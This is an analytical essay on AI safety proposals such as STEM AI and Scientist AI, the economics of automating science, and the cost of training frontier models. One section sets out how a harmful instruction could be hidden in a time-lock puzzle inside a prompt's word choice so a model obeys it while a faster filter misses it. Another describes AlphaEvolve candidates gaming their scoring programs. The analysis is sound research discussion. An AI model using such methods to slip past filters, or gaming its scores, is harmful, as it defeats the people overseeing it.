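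The last few years have mostly gone as he expected. Agents produced the Navier–Stokes proof, for example. Weather models remain useful without making decisions, though agents can use them as tools. Bengio's guard avoids some of this pressure because it would work alongside an agent instead of replacing it. But it would have to recognise harmful behaviour in an agent that might be smarter than the guard or have more time to think.

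### Can one AI reliably guard another?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that some AI systems would defeat any efficient filter without access to their internals. A filter here is a program that checks the prompts going into a language model or the answers coming out.

Their main theorem applies to any source of harmless prompts that can produce a very large variety of them. For any such source, there is some language model, and some way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

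The proof assumes that "time-lock puzzles" exist. These are quick to make but take a long time to solve, however many computers work on them. In a small example, the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. Finding the answer, 16, directly takes ten steps, one after another. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can instead subtract 1 from each prime and multiply the results, 6 and 10, to get 60. They then divide 2^10, or 1,024, by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and calculate that 2^4 is 16. If the two primes are hundreds of digits long and the puzzle needs billions of squarings, only its maker can use this shortcut.

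An attacker could hide a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, and hide the puzzle in the apparently random choice of words in an ordinary prompt. The model runs for long enough to solve the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs for less time can't solve it and detects only a normal request.

Ball and colleagues prove four other results:

| What the filter does | What it can't reliably stop | What the proof assumes |
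|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | Harmful prompts from a user who shares a secret key with the model | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Checks prompts | Harmful prompts from a user who knows the model's public key | Public-key encryption is secure |
| Checks answers | Harmful answers that look just like safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist |
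| Rewrites prompts | Harmful prompts that survive the rewriting | Hidden watermarks can survive the same changes |

Ball and colleagues use these theorems to criticise Scientist AI. If one Scientist AI proposes experiments and a stronger one checks them, they argue, the checker may still miss a dangerous proposal. If the proposer is trustworthy enough to rule this out, they see no clear need for the checker. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guard must be as intelligent as the agent it watches, and Ball and colleagues ask why anyone would then use the untrusted agent. One possible answer is that the agent can do things, while the Scientist AI can only judge them.

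The theorems prove only that models with these hidden behaviours can exist. Ball and colleagues admit that the ones they construct may be contrived, and ordinary training might never produce one. The results also apply only to guards outside the model, so they don't rule out inspecting its internals, as Hubinger wanted to do with STEM AI. A prompt filter is hard to build partly because it must let through many kinds of harmless requests. A system that accepted only a short, fixed form with a few numbers would leave much less room for a hidden message, though it would also be much less useful.

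### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

One way to compare these proposals is by which of three properties each one limits. Autonomy is the ability to act independently, generality is the range of things a system can do, and intelligence is how well it does them. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of all three, which is the hardest kind of system to control. A robotic lawnmower is autonomous but neither general nor especially intelligent. A self-driving car that was better than any human driver would be autonomous and intelligent but not general, because it couldn't do much except drive.

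| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Low | Low | High in one subject |
| Hubinger's STEM AI | Depends on the design | Limited by leaving people out | High |
| Ngo's forgetful scientist | Limited to short tasks | Broad within science | High |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | Low by design | High | High |
| An agent built on a leading general model | High | High | High |

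STEM AI and Scientist AI therefore fail in different ways. If a STEM AI learned about people after all, it might be able to deceive its inspectors. A Scientist AI would already know about people if someone put it in charge of a robot or a company. A developer could combine the two proposals in a system that neither knew about people nor acted on its own, but that system would have even more trouble competing with an agent.

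The table is about whether people can stay in control of a system, and AlphaFold 2 does very well by this standard. But even when a system is easy to control, its safety depends on who controls it.

### When the AI does exactly as it is told

An AI that only does science can be dangerous without being misaligned, because people can use it to cause harm. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes a model that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used to design new medicines and avoid toxic ones. For a security conference, the company's researchers made the model look for toxicity instead, and in less than six hours it suggested 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons. The model had no goals of its own and no concept of a weapon, and was only doing the task it was given. The researchers didn't make any of the molecules, and turning a suggested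 molecule into a working weapon would take much more work.

Jonas Sandbrink drew a similar distinction for biology in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Misuse* (2023). A chatbot might give more people access to dangerous knowledge that experts already have. A specialised design tool is harder for a beginner to use, but it might let experts cause more harm than is currently possible. A broad STEM AI would be closer to a design tool, but if it were also easy to use, it could create both problems.

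Even pure mathematics can be harmful. A fast way to find the prime factors of very large numbers would break encryption that banks and governments rely on, and it is the kind of result a STEM AI might be asked to find.

The "vulnerable world" that worried Hubinger comes from Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixture of benefit and harm). A black ball would be a technology that destroys civilisation by default. Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from common materials. Among billions of people, a few would probably have used them.

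A successful STEM AI would make discoveries much faster. Some would be defences, such as better vaccines or sensors, and its owners could choose to work on those first. But the cost of using AI would keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so a high price would protect the world only briefly.

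Many of the proposed safeguards work outside the model. Companies that make DNA can screen their orders, for example, and developers can restrict who uses their most dangerous tools. General models also offer some protection, because they can sometimes recognise and refuse malicious requests. A STEM AI couldn't do this well, because the same question about a virus might come from someone designing a vaccine or someone designing a weapon, and telling them apart requires some understanding of people. Its owners would have to judge every request themselves or use a general model to do it.

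## Would automated science and engineering transform the economy?

Automating science and engineering would probably transform the economy eventually, but a system that automated only the thinking would do so much more slowly than its thinking speed suggests. People would still have to run the experiments, build the factories and persuade others to use the results. How much this matters depends on how much of research is thinking and how much economic growth comes from research. Kokotajlo's Skunkworks scenario is a useful starting point because it automates only one part of engineering, the search for a good design.

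### From antennas to Skunkworks

In 2006, NASA's ST5 mission carried antennas that a computer program had designed by simulated evolution. The program started with random wire shapes, simulated how well each one would send and receive radio signals, kept the best, altered them slightly and simulated the new versions. After many rounds, it produced a shape like a bent paper clip. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, a pair of evolved antennas reached 93% efficiency, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional antennas a contractor had already designed for the mission. The evolved antenna also took less work to design and make.

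Kokotajlo multiplies this loop in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*. Engineers already test many designs in simulation before they build anything, as SpaceX did with its Raptor rocket engine. He imagines each simulation using a million times more compute. A search program then generates 1,000 variations of each design and repeats the process for 1,000 generations. Together these use up the whole of his extra compute:

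1,000,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 10^12

The giant game-playing system OmegaStar might also choose the alterations, so the search would no longer be blind.

Kokotajlo asks why Skunkworks would be a big deal and answers, "I'm not sure it would be." He suggests that it might help to design nanomachines, given how well AlphaFold 2 had done with proteins. Yet he also writes that all five of his research programmes would probably produce something transformative within five years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI in his imagined world at 90%. Most of that confidence must therefore come from the other four programmes. Skunkworks is still a partial hedge, because it doesn't rely on language models continuing to improve as they grow.

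### What would the extra compute buy?

A simulation of air flowing around a wing divides space into small cells and time into short steps. If engineers halve the width of the cells, they need eight times as many, because space has three dimensions. They usually need twice as many time steps too, since the calculation breaks down if anything crosses more than about one cell per step. Halving the width therefore costs 16 times as much. A grid that is *r* times finer costs *r*^4 times as much, so a millionfold increase in compute buys

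*r* = 1,000,000^(1/4) ≈ 32

A million times more compute would make weather models usefully finer. A model with cells 10 km wide could have cells about 300 metres wide, and individual thunderclouds would start to appear in it. The gain in chemistry would be smaller. The compute needed for one standard, very accurate method of calculating how electrons behave grows with roughly the seventh power of the size of the molecule, so a million times more would let chemists use it on molecules only about seven times larger. Other methods need less compute but are less accurate, and a designer of nanomachines would want to model large molecules accurately.

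The search has diminishing returns as well. If the quality of randomly chosen designs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 would typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Trying a thousand times more designs would therefore increase the best one's margin over the average by only about half. Evolution does better because each generation starts from the winners of the last, but it works only if small changes to slightly worse designs can produce good ones.

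More detailed simulations aren't necessarily more accurate. A reader who worked in aerospace commented that engineers often lack good experimental data, for example on how propellant sloshes around a tank without gravity. Collecting such data is slow, and could easily take longer than the few years in the thought experiment. Kokotajlo agreed that even his full budget wouldn't produce perfect simulations, but argued that existing ones are accurate enough to be useful, so better ones should be more useful. He didn't know whether they would be useful enough to be transformative.

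A reviewer on LessWrong made the more basic objection that the scenario lists inputs but no outcomes. Kokotajlo specifies how much compute goes into simulation and into search, but not what engineers could then build. The reviewer thought one sentence saying that extra compute would presumably help with engineering simulations would have done just as well. Kokotajlo replied that he had left readers to draw the conclusions partly for lack of time and space, and partly because he was wary of arguing too forcefully online for ways to build something so powerful.

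The reviewer was right about Skunkworks. To show that it would transform the economy, someone would have to name a valuable machine that engineers can't build today because they can't simulate it well enough. The antenna is close to a best case for this kind of search, because physicists know the laws of radio waves exactly, a computer can apply them with little computing power, and anyone with some wire can build the result. Few products that would transform an economy are this easy to simulate and build.

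### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has since used the same loop to improve computer programs. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that needs only a starting program and a way to score it. AlphaEvolve shows a language model an earlier program from its database, along with other successful programs for inspiration. The model proposes an edit, and the system runs the edited program, scores it and adds it to the database. Easy tests can come first, so that poor programs fail before they use much computing. Testing a promising candidate can take around 100 hours of computing.

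Those resource demands are manageable because the edits are intelligent. FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, needed millions of suggestions from small language models and evolved at most 20 lines of code. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of suggestions and can evolve hundreds of lines. Better guesses replaced much of the brute-force search. Kokotajlo hoped OmegaStar would do the same for engineering. AlphaEvolve makes its guesses with Gemini, so a working system similar to the Skunkworks scenario depends on a general model.

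Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems where the goal is to find the best possible arrangement or construction. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969.

Google's own computers have benefited too. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve discovered recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria's *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (2025). A year after the launch, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed results from a much wider range of fields:

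| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Designing circuits for a quantum computer | 10 times lower error than earlier circuits |
| Planning delivery routes for FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient, saving over 15,000 km a year |
| Designing rules for what a computer keeps in fast memory | Two days, instead of months of human effort |

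AlphaEvolve also proposed a circuit that Google built into its next generation of AI chips. These improvements are valuable, and some would have taken engineers a long time to find. But most make an existing product somewhat better, and customers may never notice. All of them came from problems whose solutions could be scored automatically. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring manual experiments are outside AlphaEvolve's scope.

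Even an automatic score can mislead. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, describes "meaningless progress", in which the score rises but the solution doesn't improve. For example, a candidate program might get a high score by returning a type of data that the scoring program doesn't handle correctly. The Skunkworks search would have a million chances per design to find a similar flaw in a simulator. A more detailed simulator should contain fewer flaws, but a longer search is more likely to find those that remain. An engineer could end up with an engine that works well in simulation but not in reality, and would have to build one to find out.

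### Learned stand-ins for simulators

Much of the speedup in simulation has come from neural networks that learn to imitate a simulator, rather than from faster computers, which Kokotajlo assumed would be the source. The software company Schrödinger, for example, uses networks that predict the forces between atoms instead of calculating them from quantum mechanics each time. AlphaEvolve made these networks about four times faster to train and run. A technical lead at Schrödinger told Google DeepMind that customers could now screen candidate molecules in days instead of months.

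Electricity grids pose a similar problem. Operators have to set each generator's output without overloading any line, and the exact calculation is slow. Google DeepMind had trained a network to propose answers quickly, but only 14% of them satisfied all the physical limits. After AlphaEvolve improved the network, over 88% did.

Some stand-ins are far faster than the simulators they replace. Caltech described a neural operator for fusion plasma that runs a million times faster than standard methods. Kokotajlo wanted the same factor for each simulation, but he wanted to use it to add detail, whereas a stand-in produces roughly the old detail faster. It learns from existing simulations or measurements, so it can't be expected to correct physics that its training data got wrong. Stand-ins therefore help a great deal with searching through designs, but much less with predicting something that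 nobody has managed to simulate or measure.

### Automating all of science

Karnofsky has made a stronger claim about a much more complete kind of automation, which he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"). PASTA would be one or more AI systems that could do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. He thinks this would be enough to transform the world.

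Karnofsky argues that new technology depends on people having ideas, and that the number of people grows slowly. PASTA would remove that limit because its owners could copy it. If the copies could also find cheaper ways to make and run more copies, each success would increase the number of researchers available for the next one. He thinks the result could be an explosion of new technology, perhaps including digital people.

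PASTA is much broader than a STEM AI. "Everything people now do" includes hiring technicians, arguing with suppliers and getting permission for a trial. A system that knew nothing about people couldn't do these things, so it would be only a component of PASTA, and Karnofsky's argument doesn't automatically apply to it.

Hubinger's hope that protein folding or nanotechnology could outweigh every other use of advanced AI depends on particular breakthroughs. AlphaFold 2 was a partial test of the protein folding example, and it has been a major advance in biology but has not transformed the economy. Knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a medicine, and most of the later steps take place in laboratories and hospitals. Nanotechnology could still prove Hubinger right, since a machine that built things atom by atom would change manufacturing directly.

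Karnofsky considered the gap between automating most of science and automating all of it to be the weakest point in his case. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he raises the possibility that AI could do 99% of the work but be unable to run the experiments or get regulators to approve them. The last 1% might then hold back everything else. He accepts that his conclusions require extreme automation and that he hasn't shown how anyone would achieve it.

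He answers that AI might only need to automate the development of better computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, rather than the whole economy. These could supply more energy, metal and computing power, which would in turn be used to produce still more. But robots that could mine ore and staff factories could do a large share of the world's physical work, so this version of automated science looks close to automating the whole economy.

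### Does growth come from research?

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think most people in AI have the priorities backwards. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research and development (R&D). Their evidence is a breakdown of how much more American workers produced per hour each year between 1988 and 2022:

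| Source of growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| R&D paid for by private companies | 0.2 |
| R&D paid for by the public | 0.2 |
| Better management, learning on the job and similar improvements | 0.4 |
| More equipment per worker, and other changes | 1.1 |
| Total | 1.9 |

R&D accounts for only about a fifth of the total. Erdil and Barnett then compare what AI could add by replacing each kind of work. Economists estimate that 10% more labour raises American output by about 6%. A 10% increase in R&D probably raises it about a fifth as much. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for R&D. Erdil and Barnett calculate that even if research were responsible for all the growth that extra labour and equipment can't explain, its effect would be only half that of labour.

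The breakdown probably understates research's contribution, however. When a company buys its first industrial robot, the statistics record an investment in equipment, although the company couldn't have bought the robot before somebody invented it. In the simplest standard model of growth, better technology eventually leads companies to invest more, and this extra investment adds about two-thirds as much growth as the technology does directly. On that basis, R&D's contribution rises substantially, from 0.4 points to nearly 0.7, but is still only about a third of the total.

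Erdil and Barnett also concede that a technology that fully automated R&D, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. An economy that grows at 2% a year doubles in 35 years, while one that grows at 5% doubles in 14. Sustained for a few generations, such a change could well match the industrial revolution. But Erdil and Barnett claim the same technology would be worth even more in offices, shops and factories.

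### Would AI automate research first?

Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will take over a large share of more routine jobs before it can do everything that scientific research requires. Many people expect AI to automate science first, because research looks like pure reasoning, at which AI is very good. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that an official American survey lists for medical scientists, and judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone, such as writing articles and grant applications. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

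Counting tasks doesn't measure how much of a scientist's time each one takes, and the pair's labels were guesses. Some of the tasks they classified as needing more than abstract reasoning, such as planning studies, mainly require an AI to work independently for a long time, which AI agents have since become much better at. Others, such as preparing tissue, still require manual work.

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives several reasons why AI research might be automated early. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so even an expensive replacement could pay for itself. Their work faces little regulation, and AI companies understand it better than any other job. Research also tolerates failure, since one brilliant idea can make up for nine bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. The reply also argues that R&D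 could matter more for power than for income, since a government competing with rivals would probably automate weapons and chip design before shops.

In 2026, AI was settling famous problems in mathematics while people still did most routine jobs. This fits that reply better than a simple story in which routine jobs are automated first. But mathematics is also the clearest example of a subject requiring only abstract reasoning, which Erdil and Barnett had said AI would do well. The slow progress in materials science is closer to what they expected from the rest of research.

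Other critics objected to the way Erdil and Barnett measured value. A commenter on the forum pointed out that a cure for cancer would be worth far more to people than it added to economic output. A LessWrong reader asked whether curing all disease wouldn't be more valuable to them personally than automating jobs. In the discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, one of the pair replied that he expected AI to match people at practically everything in the long run, but didn't see how this refuted the argument. He also distinguished technological progress from formal R&D, because progress depends on the wider economy that supplies laboratories, equipment and practical experience. A rich, automated economy might therefore cure cancer sooner than one that had automated only its scientists.

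### How much faster could research go?

AlphaEvolve provides a small example of a bottleneck. It made one important piece of the code that trains Gemini 23% faster, according to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, but this shortened the whole training run by only 1%. That piece must have accounted for only about 5% of the training time, so even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%.

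The same calculation works for research. If *p* is the share of time that goes on thinking, and AI makes thinking *s* times faster while everything else takes as long as before, then

research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

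If thinking takes half of research time, even an infinitely fast thinker can only double the speed of research, and a very fast one would achieve most of that gain. Karnofsky's figure of 99% would allow research to go up to 100 times faster, which would surely be transformative. The possible speedup therefore depends on the share of research time spent thinking, which varies enormously between subjects. Mathematicians need little besides thought, which helps explain why AI could change mathematics so quickly.

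Medicine is near the other extreme. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and testing and manufacturing took up most of that time. An instant design would have saved only two days, though AI might have shortened the years of earlier research that made the quick design possible. Even 11 months was extraordinarily fast, since a new medicine more commonly spends about seven or eight years in human trials and regulatory review.

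Nuclear power has a different bottleneck, which is the time it takes to permit and build a plant. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for a site permit for two new reactors in 2006. Builders poured the first concrete for one of them in 2013, and that reactor began commercial operation in 2023. Construction took ten of those 17 years, and much of the rest went on permits and preparation. Once the owners had chosen a reactor, a brilliant AI physicist could have done little to speed up the project.

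The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the time for everything else as fixed. Good thinking can replace some experiments. A chemist who can predict which nine of ten reactions will fail has to try only one, and an engineer might design a reactor that a factory could assemble in months. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A common formula that allows for this is

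research speed-up = (*ps*^*ρ* + 1 − *p*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *p* is best read as the importance of thinking at the start. When σ = 0.5, this formula is the same as the simpler one. Epoch AI cites an estimate of σ = 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If that figure also held for thought and experiment, and the two began as equally important, instant thinking would make research about five times as fast, rather than twice as fast. If σ were 1 or above, the speedup would have no upper limit. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for research, and a fairly small difference in it could determine whether automated thinking is helpful or transformative.

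AI could increase the number of new medicines even if trials stayed slow. Only about one in ten medicines that enter human trials reaches the market. If AI chose candidates so well that five in ten succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, although each would still take years. Companies could also run more trials at once, until they ran out of hospitals or volunteers. After a long delay, many new treatments would arrive in a short time.

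### The economy in 2026

American productivity is growing at a healthy rate, but far below a transformative one. Output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to preliminary government figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026*. The annual rate assumes that one quarter's growth continues for a year, so it varies a lot from quarter to quarter. Productivity was 2.1% higher than in the same quarter of 2025.

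The annual figures show no sign of acceleration. US productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*. A year earlier, The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* had reported an even stronger quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9%, and suggested that AI spending had probably fuelled it. Yet productivity had risen by only 1.9% over the previous 12 months.

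Since late 2019 productivity has risen by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. At the new rate it would double in 32 years instead of 47. AI may have contributed to the faster growth, but the period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times faster than it does now. If productivity grew by 20% a year, it would double in less than four years.

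These figures test broad automation better than they test automated science. If AI were already doing a large share of ordinary work, output per hour should be rising much faster. Workers' share of output did fall to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. Widespread automation could cause such a fall, but so could many other things. Research takes longer to affect these figures. The Navier–Stokes proof appeared in September, and even a discovery with obvious uses would take years to become a product.

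Companies also have to change before they can use a discovery. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They still call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They also see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

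Google could use AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule quickly because it owned the computers and could measure the result. A hospital that wanted to use a new treatment would have to train its staff, satisfy regulators and agree on who pays. A general model might help with some of this work, by drafting regulatory applications or teaching nurses, but a STEM AI would have to leave all of it to people.

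## Could a small team build transformative AI?

With today's methods, a team of a few dozen people would probably need billions of dollars' worth of computing to build transformative AI. At least one such team has raised that much. A team without the money would need a new way of building AI that needs far less computing, and nobody has found one yet. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects somebody to find one and thinks the group that does could be very small.

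### One gaming graphics card

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends a scenario that was common among people worried about AI ten or twenty years ago, in which a small team builds a superintelligence in a very short time, with so little compute that the machine could sit in a basement. ("Foom" is slang for the sudden leap to superintelligence.) Byrnes thinks more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance now expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence instead. He doesn't think language models will ever become superintelligent.

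Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and he thinks they all use more or less the same learning method, starting from random connections. The plan for the whole brain has to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of information, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple, very powerful learning method that AI researchers haven't discovered.

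An AI that learned this way wouldn't need a separate project to prepare it for each job. A person can get better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning her brain. Byrnes expects that the AI would similarly work out industrial design or robotics by itself if it had a reason to.

He guesses that training such a system to human level would take about one gaming graphics card, based on his views about what the brain computes. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten H100s, a standard Nvidia chip for AI, and finish in a couple of weeks. His later post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a price of $73 for three hours on eight H100s, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that price, the run would cost about $10,000.

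He also guesses that getting from a version that seems irrelevant to superintelligence would take perhaps only 0 to 30 person-years of work. Ten people could do 30 person-years of work in three years. He estimates that the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* assumes the same step takes millions of person-years.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI would learn. Language models became useful early because they copy human writing, but Byrnes thinks this also ties them to what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work things out from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go, and would be unimpressive for a long time. By the time it could do valuable intellectual work, its developers would have solved almost every problem that could hold it back. A little more effort and training would then make it more capable than people. If the developers got stuck, they could look for missing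 details in about 100,000 neuroscience papers.

The figure of 30 person-years excludes the hardest part, finding the method. Byrnes acknowledges that researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem without success, and he guesses that the answer is 5 to 25 years away. Many groups would probably fail before one succeeded, so a small team's chances look much worse before the discovery than after it. He also concedes that such a profitable idea rarely goes unnoticed for years, though it does happen, as it did with wheeled suitcases.

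### Would the first version be so cheap?

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the first useful version would be expensive and arrive gradually. Early versions of any new method are inefficient, but the largest computers can make up for that. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with a language model, which would make it useful sooner and progress more gradual.

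Greenblatt also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, but developing them took years of research. The brain looks considerably more complicated to him.

Greenblatt imagines an early system a thousand times less efficient than the brain. If Byrnes is right that a system as efficient as the brain would cost $10,000 to train, this early one would cost about $10 million, which is too much for a hobbyist but well within reach of a start-up. If Byrnes's estimate is a hundred times too low, it would cost $1 billion. Greenblatt's objection therefore makes it unlikely that a small team with no money could build transformative AI, but a small team with rich investors could still do it.

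Going from human level to far above it could be more expensive. Greenblatt considers a Go program that starts two standard deviations above the average player and ends up at 7.5, well beyond any person. Judging by AlphaZero, he thinks this would take 30 to 300 times as much compute, which would raise Byrnes's $10,000 to somewhere between $300,000 and $3 million. But Greenblatt expects lower returns for AI in general, with each tenfold increase in compute adding only about 1.2 standard deviations once systems match the best people. If that rate held for the whole climb, the increase would be

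10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000

and the cost would be close to $400 million. The two assumptions differ by less than a factor of four in how much each tenfold increase achieves, but that is enough to decide whether the project needs a research grant or a very large investor.

### Are language models only research tools?

Even if Byrnes is right about the cortex, he could be wrong about who will discover how it works. In 2025 he expected language models to help researchers find the new method only the way search engines and software libraries do. If language models could do more of the work, the large companies that run the most models would have a much better chance of finding it first.

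Byrnes had pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which then had a $1 million prize and no proof, to show that money and fame don't guarantee an answer. He added that some proofs are short and elegant but still take a huge amount of work to discover. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*. The shorter version fits Byrnes's idea that something much simpler can be hidden inside a difficult problem. But a language model did most of the work of finding it, which no search engine has ever done.

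Byrnes had already adjusted his view a little. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that he should never have said language models would "plateau". He said they could keep improving and still lack some abilities, just as chess engines keep getting better at chess. He supposed that, if forced to guess earlier, he would have underestimated how powerful they would become. He still thought they struggled more the further they went from their training data.

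Byrnes defended the rest of his position that summer in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026). When a model learns to predict text, it learns something from every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and get a single score. Byrnes estimates that even if half of a model's training compute went to reinforcement learning with checkable answers, this might provide only 0.01% of the information it learned. AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed centuries of human knowledge about Go and chess in 72-hour training runs.

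He told readers of the post that people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He contrasted the AI proof about unit distances, which mathematicians could understand with ideas they already had, with number theory, which took people 200 years to build. He wrote this before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, which are much harder to describe as small additions to existing knowledge.

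Readers objected that the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. One pointed out that a program for reinforcement learning can fit in 500 lines of code, so better general reasoning might also take up little space in a model. Another noted that mathematical discoveries often need only one small new idea that rearranges familiar ones. This is awkward for Byrnes in particular, because the simpler the undiscovered method is, the more likely it seems that a language model could reach it by rearranging ideas already in the research literature.

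Language models also do a growing share of AI research. Claude has led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development since August 2026 and taken part in more than 90% of it, according to the company's own index, described in Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and attributed much of the difference to AI, as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. The estimate is rough, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic removed so much detail from the published version that outsiders can't easily check it.

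A system that leads a quarter of a company's AI research is more than a research tool in Byrnes's sense. But METR also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Finding a new way to learn would be that kind of contribution, so Byrnes may still be right about the step he considers most important.

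### The price of a training run

Without a new method, a small team would have to train a model roughly as large companies do. The main cost is easy to estimate from the size of the training run, the speed of the chips and their rental price.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two ways to work out the speed. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 older chips for 90 to 100 days. That run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each chip did roughly 10^14 useful operations a second. The H100 is about three times as good, which suggests 3 × 10^14. The article also estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of OpenAI's 500,000 chips for three months, which works out at 5 × 10^14. Taking 4 × 10^14 as a middle figure, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs

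10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

The team would have to rent 32,000 chips for three months, which would cost about $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. Byrnes's brain-like system would be about 20,000 times cheaper.

A leading model may need less than this. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. A few of the richest start-ups could therefore pay for a final training run like Anthropic's. But the final run uses only part of the compute a developer needs.

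Developers have to run many experiments to learn which ideas work, and some large runs fail. They also need compute to run the finished model. If all of OpenAI's 500,000 chips had been H100s, they could have completed a 10^26 FLOP run in about six days, which suggests the company used them mostly for other work. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to running models. Renting 500,000 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each would cost about $13 billion, more than 60 times the cost of the 10^26 FLOP run.

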